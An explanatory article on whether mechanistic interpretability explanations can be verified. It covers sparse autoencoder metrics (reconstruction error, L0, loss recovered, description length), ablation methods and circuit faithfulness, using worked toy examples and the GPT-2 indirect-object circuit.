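# Whether mechanistic interpretability can be verified, and how loss-based scores differ from human understanding

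## What would it mean to verify an explanation of a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it computes. A large language model has billions of them. An automatic procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to lower the training loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on its training data. The finished network may work very well, but this procedure doesn't produce an explanation of how it works. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats the researcher Christopher Olah's comparison of mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which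 contains all the instructions but not the programmer's reasons for them.

Peer review alone doesn't settle whether to believe an explanation of a neural network. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave credible-looking but contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found each of them partly correct, and traced the apparent conflict to experimental methods that made the two results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues worry that people who might want to rely on such findings in medical diagnosis or self-driving systems have no standard way to audit them.

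### A network small enough to see whole

Most of the basic ideas fit into a toy network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built for the purpose. It takes in five numbers, squeezes them down to two, and tries to rebuild the original five:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

x is the list of five inputs and x′ is the rebuilt list. W is a grid of weights with two rows and five columns, Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, and b holds five more weights, one offset for each output. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The two numbers in h are activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces while processing one input. Activations change with every input, but the weights are fixed once training ends. The training loss is the sum of the squared differences between each input and its rebuilt copy, each multiplied by an importance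 that the researchers assign to that input.

Each of the five inputs stands for a feature, a property of the input that the network supposedly represents internally. In a vision model, a feature might be a curve or a floppy ear, and in a language model, it might be a reference to a particular famous person. The toy model's designers know what its features are because they chose them, but nobody knows what the features of a real network are.

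Each column of W is an arrow in a plane, showing the direction in which the network stores one feature. A plane has room for only two arrows at right angles. When all five features are active most of the time, training gives the two most important ones an axis each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stores all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and the superposition hypothesis holds that real networks also represent more features than they have dimensions by letting them overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that even in the toy model, with all features equally important, the best solution may leave some out rather than overlap them, depending on the data and the width of the network.

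The overlap can make the network rebuild its input wrongly, as an idealised version of the pentagon shows. In this version, the arrows have length one and sit 72 degrees apart, every offset is −0.35, and each feature is either on (1) or off (0). When only feature 1 is on, the five outputs before the offset are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The offset and the ReLU set all but the first to zero, so the network recovers the right feature, though its value is somewhat too low. When features 1 and 3 are on together, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along feature 2. The network's output is then positive for feature 2, which was off, and zero for features 1 and 3, which were on. Such pairs seldom occur in sparse data, so the mistake adds little to the loss and training does not remove it.

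A decomposition expresses a network's activations or weights as a combination of simpler parts. Writing h as a sum of five arrows, each scaled by how active its feature is, decomposes the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) decomposes the weights of the same toy network, writing W as a sum of grids that each keep one column of W and are zero everywhere else. The reasoning is that the network uses a column only when the matching feature is on, so removing the columns for inactive features hardly affects the output.

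Researchers have to find the directions in a language model before they can write its activations as sums of them. Individual neurons are a poor guide because many respond to several unrelated things. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that latents correspond to features.

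### Decompose, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three stages: decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. For the toy network, a researcher would split the plane into five arrows, describe one of them as carrying feature 1, and then run experiments to test that description.

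Decomposition, description and validation can now all be scored automatically. For a decomposition, the score is built into the method, because an SAE trains by reducing its reconstruction error while keeping few latents active. To score descriptions, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a procedure in which a language model drafts a description of a latent from examples that activate it, then predicts which sequences in a fresh set will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. For validation, one common technique is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on a corrupted prompt, inserts the activation that one component had on the clean prompt, and measures how much this restores the original output. A person still chooses the prompts and the output measure, and Lan and colleagues point out that changing the measure can change which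 components look most important.

None of these numbers shows that the parts are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose true features were known. They packed 3,200 features, some common and most rare, into 100 dimensions and trained four SAE designs on the result. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would ordinarily be considered decent reconstruction. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all from the most frequent, and the best design recovered 43%.

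The same researchers also tested SAEs on real language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared normally trained SAEs with constrained versions, in which some parts were held at or near their random starting values. The automatic description score was 0.90 for the trained SAEs and 0.87 for the constrained ones. This suggests that a high description score is easy to get and means little without such a baseline. It doesn't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing, since the constrained versions could still adjust their other parts.

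### Four meanings of "verifiable"

People who call an explanation verifiable may mean that anyone can recompute its score, that it could fail a causal test, that a mathematical guarantee backs it, or that it demonstrably improves what a person can predict or do. The idealised pentagon is small enough to check a single explanation in all four senses. The explanation is that the network copies its inputs, meaning *each output is on exactly when its own input is on*.

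A recomputable score for the copying explanation is the share of inputs on which it matches the network. If each feature is on 10% of the time, independently of the others, then no feature is on in 59% of inputs and exactly one is on in another 33%. The explanation is right in all of these cases, and also when the active features are two or three neighbours on the pentagon. In total it matches the network on about 96% of inputs, and anyone with the fifteen weights and a list of inputs will get the same figure. But the score depends on the choice of inputs as much as on the explanation. If each feature is on half the time, the same explanation of the same network scores 50%.

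A causal test checks a prediction about what happens when someone intervenes on the network. Feature 1 is on, and the experimenter also switches on feature 3. If the network copies, output 1 should stay lit. It goes dark, so the explanation has failed. The explanation would have passed if the experimenter had switched on feature 2 instead, so the value of the test depends on who picks the intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress a further limit in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*: an intervention may show that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what the component does, because several accounts of its role can predict the same effect.

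A mathematical guarantee covers every case within its scope, no matter who picks the examples. The toy model's five on-off features give only 32 possible inputs, so one can check them all. The copying explanation holds for 16 and fails for the other 16. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way, so the practical question is which weaker claims researchers can still guarantee. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines which claims about mechanism a finite number of experiments can certify, and how few experiments would be enough.

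In the remaining sense, an explanation is verifiable if we can show that people who have it predict the network's behaviour, answer questions about it or change it in new cases better than people who lack it. The copying explanation does badly on this test, despite its reproducible score of 96%. Anyone who knew that the network had been trained to rebuild its input would already have guessed that it copies, so the explanation doesn't help them on ordinary inputs. On the pair of features 1 and 3, it leads them confidently to the wrong answer.

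<br>

A different explanation of the same network is that the features sit around a wheel, where neighbours support each other, and two features that aren't neighbours cancel and activate the one between them. This one-sentence explanation lets a reader predict what any pair of features will do, including the strange cases, and see that moving the features would change which pairs go wrong. It gains less than four percentage points over the copying explanation on the recomputable score, because the inputs on which the two differ are rare. Ranking explanations by that score alone would therefore show only a modest improvement, even though the copying explanation just restates the training task and the wheel explanation describes how the network does it.

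At the other extreme, a list of all fifteen weights reproduces the network perfectly. A reader with a calculator could use that list for the toy, but the equivalent list for a large model is just the model itself and explains nothing. Scores that also reward brevity are partly meant to rule this out. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* suggests, however, that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model in detail and still be brief enough for a person to grasp. This is a conjecture. Elhage and colleagues had already offered one reply, which is that if a network divides into parts that make sense independently, a person can reason about it without holding all of it in mind at once. Whether real networks divide this way is an empirical question, and the pentagon gives some reason for caution, because the meaning of one activation there depends on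 what else might be on.

A loss-based score is computed from the network, the explanation and a set of inputs, without reference to the reader. Understanding depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do, so the same explanation, with the same score, may help an engineer but not a hospital administrator. The central question is how reliably explanations with better scores make people better able to predict and control the network.

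### No agreed definition of the thing to be verified

Verifying an explanation requires knowing what it claims, but mechanistic interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description" (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026). *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* mentions one recent proposal, framed in terms of causes, but otherwise finds only informal working assumptions. Researchers assume that a network's activations hold the values of internal variables, called features. They also assume that successive layers combine features in circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts and connections that produce some behaviour. Finally, they assume that circuits together carry out algorithms, which can be described at some level that people can understand.

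Definitions of mechanistic interpretability differ on whether humans must be able to understand the explanation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include this requirement, defining the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into "human-understandable algorithms". By their definition, an accurate decomposition that no one can follow is incomplete. Hu and colleagues ask for succinct explanations that refer to internal representations and computations, but they don't mention human understanding. A very short, accurate explanation that uses unfamiliar concepts might therefore meet their definition but not Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's.

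The word "feature" has the same trouble. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and found something wrong with each:

- A feature could be any function of the input. Then "feature 1 plus feature 3" counts as much as feature 1 does, although it looks like a mixture of two things.
- A feature could be a property that humans find interpretable. But a network that predicts how proteins fold may well use some chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised, and it would be odd to say that the network had no feature there.
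- A feature could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They worked with this one, admitted that it was slightly circular, and advised against settling on any definition too early.

Four years later, Simon and colleagues still list a formal definition of features among the open problems. They attribute the delay to the difficulty of describing functions that carry meaning mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs in a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it. They describe the field as largely qualitative for now, and more reliant on human judgement than on compact laws.

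Leaving the definition of a feature open has been reasonable for exploration, and may have helped it, but it makes verification harder. Korznikov and colleagues could report that an SAE had missed more than 90% of the features only because they had put the features there themselves. No one has a list of the features in a real language model, and without a definition, researchers don't agree on what should be on it.

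## What do reconstruction and simplicity scores measure?

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they score an SAE on how closely it rebuilds the model's activations and how few latents it needs. Training an SAE involves a tradeoff between the two, and most of the scores' strengths and weaknesses result from it.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Training starts with choosing a site, the place in the language model where activations are read. A common choice is the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) read GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, where they expected many features not yet specialised for predicting the next word. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the activations from 40 billion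 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model divides text into.

For each activation x, a standard SAE does two steps of arithmetic:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vf + b

The first line is the encoder. E is a grid of weights with one row per latent, and b and c are offsets. The result, f, lists how active each latent is. The second line is the decoder. V is the dictionary, with one arrow per latent, and the decoder adds up the arrows after scaling each by its latent's value. The sum, x̂, is the rebuilt activation. The procedure then computes the SAE's own training loss:

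loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active and a larger error. The procedure adjusts E, V, b and c slightly to lower the loss, then repeats with more activations. Designs have changed a good deal since 2023, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the objective as a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity term.

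Researchers want few active latents, but a count jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no slope for training to follow. The penalty instead uses the sum of the latents' values, which does have a slope. Training could lower this sum without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every arrow, so researchers fix the arrows at length one. A subtler side effect of the penalty is shrinkage, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a single latent whose correct value is 1. If λ is also 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f. A perfect reconstruction has a loss of 1, while f = ½ has the minimum loss, 0.75. The trained SAE therefore gives the latent half its correct value.

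Several newer designs avoid shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE decides whether a latent is on separately from estimating its value, and applies the penalty only to the decision. Gao and colleagues' TopK design keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its training method penalises the number of active latents directly, using an approximate slope, and steers that number towards a target such as 10 or 100.

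None of these designs guarantees that the active latents are the right ones. Suppose an SAE has exactly the right dictionary for the idealised pentagon network, and features 1 and 3 are on together. Their combined arrow points along feature 2 and has length 0.62. The SAE can rebuild it exactly either by setting latents 1 and 3 to 1, with a penalty of 2λ, or by setting latent 2 to 0.62, with a penalty of 0.62λ. The training objective favours the second solution because it has the smaller penalty, but only the first matches the input. The second does match what the network does next, which is to switch on output 2. Reconstruction error can't distinguish the two solutions because it is zero for both.

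### Error, sparsity and loss recovered

Mean squared error (MSE) is the reconstruction error averaged over many activations. It depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess has an error of 4.0 and the SAE has an error of 0.8, the SAE leaves 20% of the variation unexplained.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. An SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 uses an average of 65 per token, with different latents active on different tokens. Its dictionary size, 25,000, can overstate how many latents it uses overall, because some never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in this sense when they took no steps to prevent it, and 7% were dead in their largest SAE when they did.

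MSE weights errors in every direction equally, although a small error in one direction may affect the language model's predictions more than a large error in another. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs at other sites, even though all left roughly similar shares of the variation unexplained.

Loss recovered measures that damage. A researcher runs the language model on ordinary text, replaces x with x̂ at the chosen site, lets the rest of the model run, and records the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The result needs a worst case for comparison. This is usually zero-ablation, which means replacing the whole activation with zeros. Then:

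loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with SAE) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the model with rebuilt activations has 3.2, and the zero-ablated model has 10.0. Loss recovered is 6.8 / 7.0, or 97.1%. Now suppose the researcher ablates by inserting the average activation instead, which gives a loss of 5.0. Loss recovered becomes 1.8 / 2.0, or 90%. The SAE, the model, and the 0.2 rise in loss are the same in both calculations.

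The zero baseline is easy to beat by a wide margin because zero ablation damages the model so much. Assigning equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, would give a loss of about 10.8, so the zero-ablated model in this example is hardly better than random guessing.

Leo Gao raised this problem when Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted their paper on the AI Alignment Forum. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, though it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the baseline was "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred the average activation, but he correctly pointed out that the choice didn't affect their comparison between two kinds of SAE. At a given site in a given model, changing the baseline rescales the scores without changing their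 order, so an SAE that brings the loss to 3.1 scores higher than one that brings it to 3.2 under either baseline. The baseline does affect how impressive a score of 97% is. Arthur Conmy, another co-author, said the main reason for using zeros was continuity with earlier work, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports loss recovered against zero-ablation.

### A small rise in loss can be a large loss of compute

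Gao suggested comparing the computing power used to train the original model with the amount needed to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in computing power, because a language model's loss falls more and more slowly as training uses more computing power.

An invented curve of roughly the right shape shows the effect. Suppose the loss is 2.0 + C^(−0.08), where C is training compute as a fraction of what the intact model received. The loss is then 3.0 with all of the compute, 3.2 with a tenth, and about 3.45 with a hundredth. Inserting the SAE that recovered 97.1% of the loss therefore raises the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute would still recover 94% against the zero baseline.

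Gao and colleagues found a gap of this kind in GPT-4. Their 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero-ablation, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Whatever the SAE left out therefore took a large amount of training compute to learn. The 10% figure is not the share of GPT-4 that the SAE explains, since a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do most of what GPT-4 can. Gao and colleagues also replaced the activations at only one layer, and an explanation of the whole network would need to cover all of them.

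That result dates from 2024, and researchers still treated it as the standard illustration in 2025. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites it to explain why so much work had gone into better SAE designs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues cite it as evidence that reconstruction errors are too high, and add figures from Makelov and colleagues for GPT-2 small. Inserting reconstructions from SAEs trained on task-specific data lowered that model's performance by 10%, compared with 40% for SAEs trained on general text. These percentages don't measure compute, so they can't show whether the GPT-4 result has improved. McDougall and colleagues report the raw rise in loss for their Gemma SAEs, and converting it to compute would require a scaling curve for that model family.

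The main practical objection to the compute measure is that it needs such a curve. Conmy noted in the forum discussion that the measure can't be calculated from the SAE and the model alone, because it requires facts about smaller models. Gao replied that the smaller models take little compute to train by comparison and often exist already. The compute figure seems worth calculating to judge how good an SAE is in absolute terms, but unnecessary for deciding which of two SAEs is better.

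### Counting bits

L0 is a crude measure of simplicity. It charges the same for picking 65 latents out of a thousand as for picking 65 out of a billion. Description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a chosen code, charges for the choice as well. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to SAEs by treating the SAE as a way to transmit activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary once. Then, for each activation, the sender names the latents that are on and gives their values. For N activations of d numbers each, and a dictionary of n arrows, this comes to roughly:

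total bits ≈ n × d × B + N × L0 × (log₂ n + B)

The first part is the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary, at B bits for each number in it. In the second part, log₂ n is the number of bits for the index that picks out one active latent, and B is the number of bits for its value. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the second part as an upper bound on the bits needed for the activations, because some latents are active more often than others and a more efficient code can use this to save bits.

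Ayonrinde and colleagues work this out for an open-source SAE trained on GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. Each active latent takes 14.6 bits for its index and 7 for its value, so each activation takes 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The dictionary adds about 134 million bits, which the savings offset after about 34,000 tokens. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE's version is approximate and explains 93% of the variation.

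They also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. L0 is then 1, the lowest it can be if any latent is active. They calculate that this takes 13,993 bits per activation, but that seems to be a mistake, because it multiplies the bits for the index by the bits for the value, while their formula adds them. Adding gives about 2,006 bits. That is still more than 1,405, so they are still right that the sparsest SAE isn't the simplest by this measure.

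To choose an SAE this way, a researcher sets a limit on error, trains many SAEs that meet it, and picks the one with the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. SAEs with few latents, many of them active at once, had latents for small fragments of digits. Very wide and sparse SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Most people would call the strokes the best explanation of the three. The result is encouraging, but MNIST is a simple dataset where people can judge the latents by eye.

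Description length and L0 can also rank SAEs differently when one of them splits a feature. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present 10% of the time. One SAE has a latent for each property, and another has separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The split version always has the lower L0 because it never needs two latents at once. If A and B are independent, though, it has a longer description, at 0.954 bits per input compared with 0.938 for the plain version. If A and B appear together 8% of the time, the split version takes only 0.685 bits. Adding a latent for "both" is sensible when the combination is common, and description length accounts for how common it is, while L0 favors the split either way.

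The rule doesn't settle every case. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, two of which are on for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, including a single latent for "blue square". The larger SAE is sparser, but it no longer represents colour and shape separately. Counting bits doesn't necessarily fix this. If latents are simply on or off, identifying the active ones takes 2 × log₂ 6 = 5.2 bits for the small SAE and log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits for the large one, so the large one still looks simpler, leaving aside the bits needed once to describe its three extra directions. A code designed for exactly one colour and one shape would need only 3.2 bits for the small SAE too. How simple an explanation looks depends partly on the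 code, and the choice of code is an assumption about the parts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues require an explanation to be independently additive as well as short. Independent additivity means that a person can understand each latent separately and then combine the explanations. A well-compressed file is short but fails this requirement, because its bits mean nothing individually. The requirement also limits how much a person has to learn, since 25,000 latents form more than 300 million pairs, and nobody could learn what each pair does. Sharkey and colleagues think description length may be a better target than sparsity, but acknowledge that perhaps no such proxy for interpretability is sufficient.

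### Perfect scores without an explanation

A useless explanation can get the best possible score on either reconstruction or simplicity. A full copy of the network, like the toy network's list of fifteen weights, reconstructs it perfectly. A one-line summary, such as "this layer always holds its average activation", gets the best simplicity score but is almost always wrong. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Gated SAE paper, noted in the forum discussion that training for sparsity alone produces this kind of explanation, with no latents active.

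Combining the two scores rules out these cases, but not every uninformative solution. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct perfectly by having a vector for every possible activation. It would have the lowest nonzero L0 but no structure for anyone to learn from. Sharkey and colleagues describe a finite version, in which a very large and sparse dictionary ends up with one latent per data point.

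The table compares these solutions with the ordinary SAE. It uses the bit counts for GPT-2 and the invented losses from the earlier example, and it spreads the bits for the ordinary SAE's dictionary over a very long text.

| What replaces the activation | L0 | Bits per activation | Model's loss | Loss recovered, zero baseline | Loss recovered, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 768 | 5,376 | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
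| One memorised arrow per activation | 1 | over 5,376 | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| An ordinary SAE | 65 | 1,405 | 3.2 | 97.1% | 90% |
| The average activation, every time | 0 | almost none | 5.0 | 71.4% | 0% |

Memorisation has ideal scores for both L0 and loss recovered, and only the bit count shows the problem. Its dictionary grows with the data, so the sender must transmit every activation in full, plus an index. The last row shows that loss recovered can be misleading when measured against the zero baseline, since an "explanation" that is the same for every input recovers 71.4% of the loss.

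### Why researchers report a curve

Suppose one SAE has an L0 of 20 and raises the model's loss by 0.3, and another has an L0 of 80 and raises it by 0.1. Neither is better on both measures. Ranking them with a single number would require deciding how much extra loss to accept for fewer active latents, and nobody knows the right amount. The λ in the training objective sets a tradeoff of this kind, but researchers vary it to get the sparsity they want, and it doesn't measure how valuable sparsity is to a reader.

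Researchers train a series of SAEs at different sparsity levels and plot error against L0. If one method has less error at every L0, it is better by these two measures, however they are weighted. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used such curves to show that Gated SAEs need about half as many active latents as standard ones for similar fidelity. They gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair, because Gated SAEs can take up to 50% more compute to train. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing errors across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach. The curve doesn't account for dictionary size, but description length does, adding one bit per active latent each time the dictionary doubles.

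The error on the curve is also an average. A rise in loss of 0.2 could mean slightly worse predictions on every token, or a rise of 4.0 on one token in twenty and no change on the rest. The difference matters a great deal to someone looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour. The reconstruction error also isn't just random noise. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who could predict much of its size and direction from the original activation with a simple linear formula, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some kinds of structure.

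Most importantly, these scores don't measure whether anyone can understand the latents, and a better trade-off between error and L0 doesn't reliably come with latents that are easier to understand. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic reported on its website, Transformer Circuits, that changing the sparsity penalty improved this trade-off but made the features significantly less interpretable. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added a direct linear path from input to output in transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output from its input. This lowered the reconstruction error but had no effect on interpretability. In a small blind study, human raters found Gated SAE features about as interpretable as standard ones, although Gated SAEs had a much better trade-off curve.

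Sparsity has no simple relationship with interpretability either. As Gao and colleagues allowed more active latents, simple text patterns described the latents less well. But up to a point, they could also more easily find a single latent that tracked a known concept, such as the sentiment of a text. McDougall and colleagues found that the number of active latents (L0) had little effect on their automatic interpretability score. They also note that researchers don't agree on any reliable measure of SAE quality, so it is hard to say which of these results should count for more.

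Gao and colleagues tried including descriptions of the latents in the reconstruction score. They automatically described each latent as a set of text patterns, used the descriptions to predict the latent values, rebuilt the activations from those predictions, and ran the model on the result. Any part of the activations that the descriptions fail to capture can then worsen the model's performance. For GPT-2 small, the descriptions preserved more of the model's performance than an account based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. That baseline is easy to beat, and text patterns limit what a description can express, but a good score on this test does require descriptions that predict what the latents do.

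## Does changing the model's internals show whether an explanation is right?

Reconstruction and simplicity scores measure how well a substitute for a network's activations performs, but they don't test what any one part of the network does. Researchers test that by ablation, which means removing the part or replacing its value while the network runs, and seeing how the output changes. If an explanation of a behaviour is right, ablating a part with an important role in it should damage the behaviour, and ablating a part it leaves out should make little difference.

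### What to put in place of a removed part

A network can't run with an activation missing, so the researcher has to replace the removed activation with another value, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation inserts zero, and mean ablation inserts the part's average activation. These two are the baselines for loss recovered. Resample ablation inserts the activation the part had on a different input, usually one picked at random.

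The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion. Suppose a component outputs 11 when a sentence is about a man and 9 when it is about a woman. Later layers use the difference to pick pronouns, but they stop working if the number falls below 5. A researcher wants to know whether this component helps the network choose between a full stop and a question mark. It doesn't, but zero ablation sets its output to 0, which breaks the later layers and disrupts the punctuation, so the component looks essential. Mean ablation inserts 10 and resample ablation inserts 9 or 11, and neither disrupts the punctuation.

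Mean and resample ablation differ when the task does depend on the component. Mean ablation inserts 10, which carries no information about the person, so the network can only guess the pronoun. Resampling often inserts the wrong information, so the network writes the wrong pronoun. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, saw this in a language model that had to name an athlete's sport. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose correctly among three sports about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they inserted activations from prompts about athletes in other sports, it was never right.

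Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues that resampling best matches what researchers usually mean by "this part doesn't matter". They mean that the part's output carries no information the task needs, and rarely that the network ignores the output altogether. Resampling tests this claim by inserting a value that the part really produces but that is unrelated to the current input. In the example, even mean ablation puts the network in a state it would not normally reach, because the component never outputs its mean value of 10.

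Activation patching runs a model on two prompts chosen to differ in one important respect, such as a name, and copies an activation from one run into the other. Copying from the run on the original ("clean") prompt into the run on the altered ("corrupted") prompt tests whether that part of the model carries enough information to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the right answer depends on that part.

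### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing the circuit stops the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. A part that only keeps later activations in their usual range may be necessary for everything the network does without being sufficient for any of it.

Redundancy is the main reason to test both. Suppose a network computes an answer along two separate paths and gets it right if either path works. The table compares this network with one that needs both paths.

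| What the researcher removes | Network where either path is enough | Network that needs both paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right answer | Right answer |
| Path 1 only | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Path 2 only | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Both paths | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

In the first network, removing either path alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates one part at a time would call both unimportant. Testing for sufficiency leads to a different mistake. If the researcher keeps path 1 and removes everything else, the network still answers correctly, so path 1 looks like a complete explanation. But if someone then disabled path 1 to stop a dangerous behaviour, the behaviour would continue.

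Removing parts in combination could reveal redundancy, but there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the parts that copy information from one token to another. They form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and redundancy could involve larger groups.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. The paper studied indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A person could do this by listing the names, dropping any that appear twice, and giving the one left.

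The circuit they found does roughly the same thing, using 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before and record where. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group, the Name Mover Heads, away from "John". The Name Movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Two more groups help detect the repetition in a different way. Another group makes the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident, and the last group consists of backups.

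Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" as the next token minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 for the full model. When they mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, it fell by 0.46, to 87% of the original. They left the other main components, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in place, so the 87% doesn't measure what the circuit's attention heads could do alone.

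Mean ablation also requires choosing which inputs to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect. The three-name average removes that information but keeps whatever is constant in such sentences, including that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 selects between the names, but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

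Wang and colleagues found the backups when they removed all three Name Movers at once. They expected this to disable the circuit, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They suspect that the training method, which disables random parts of the network to make it robust, encouraged the model to develop backups.

They responded with a stricter test called completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. In the two-path example, a circuit with only path 1 fails this test, because removing path 1 leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full model still has path 2.

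"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether its circuit was complete by removing the same attention heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their logit differences. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random or removed a whole group at a time. But a search for the most disruptive sets found some that left the two as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the model's entire original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and opposing heads did about as well on the original sufficiency score, yet random removals easily showed it to be incomplete, so a good sufficiency score is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

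The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then also repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an added sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

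### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues returned to the 87% figure two years later and asked how much of it was due to the circuit and how much to the way of measuring it. They listed six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to ablate whole parts, single connections between them, or complete paths
- what value to insert
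- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to disrupt a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

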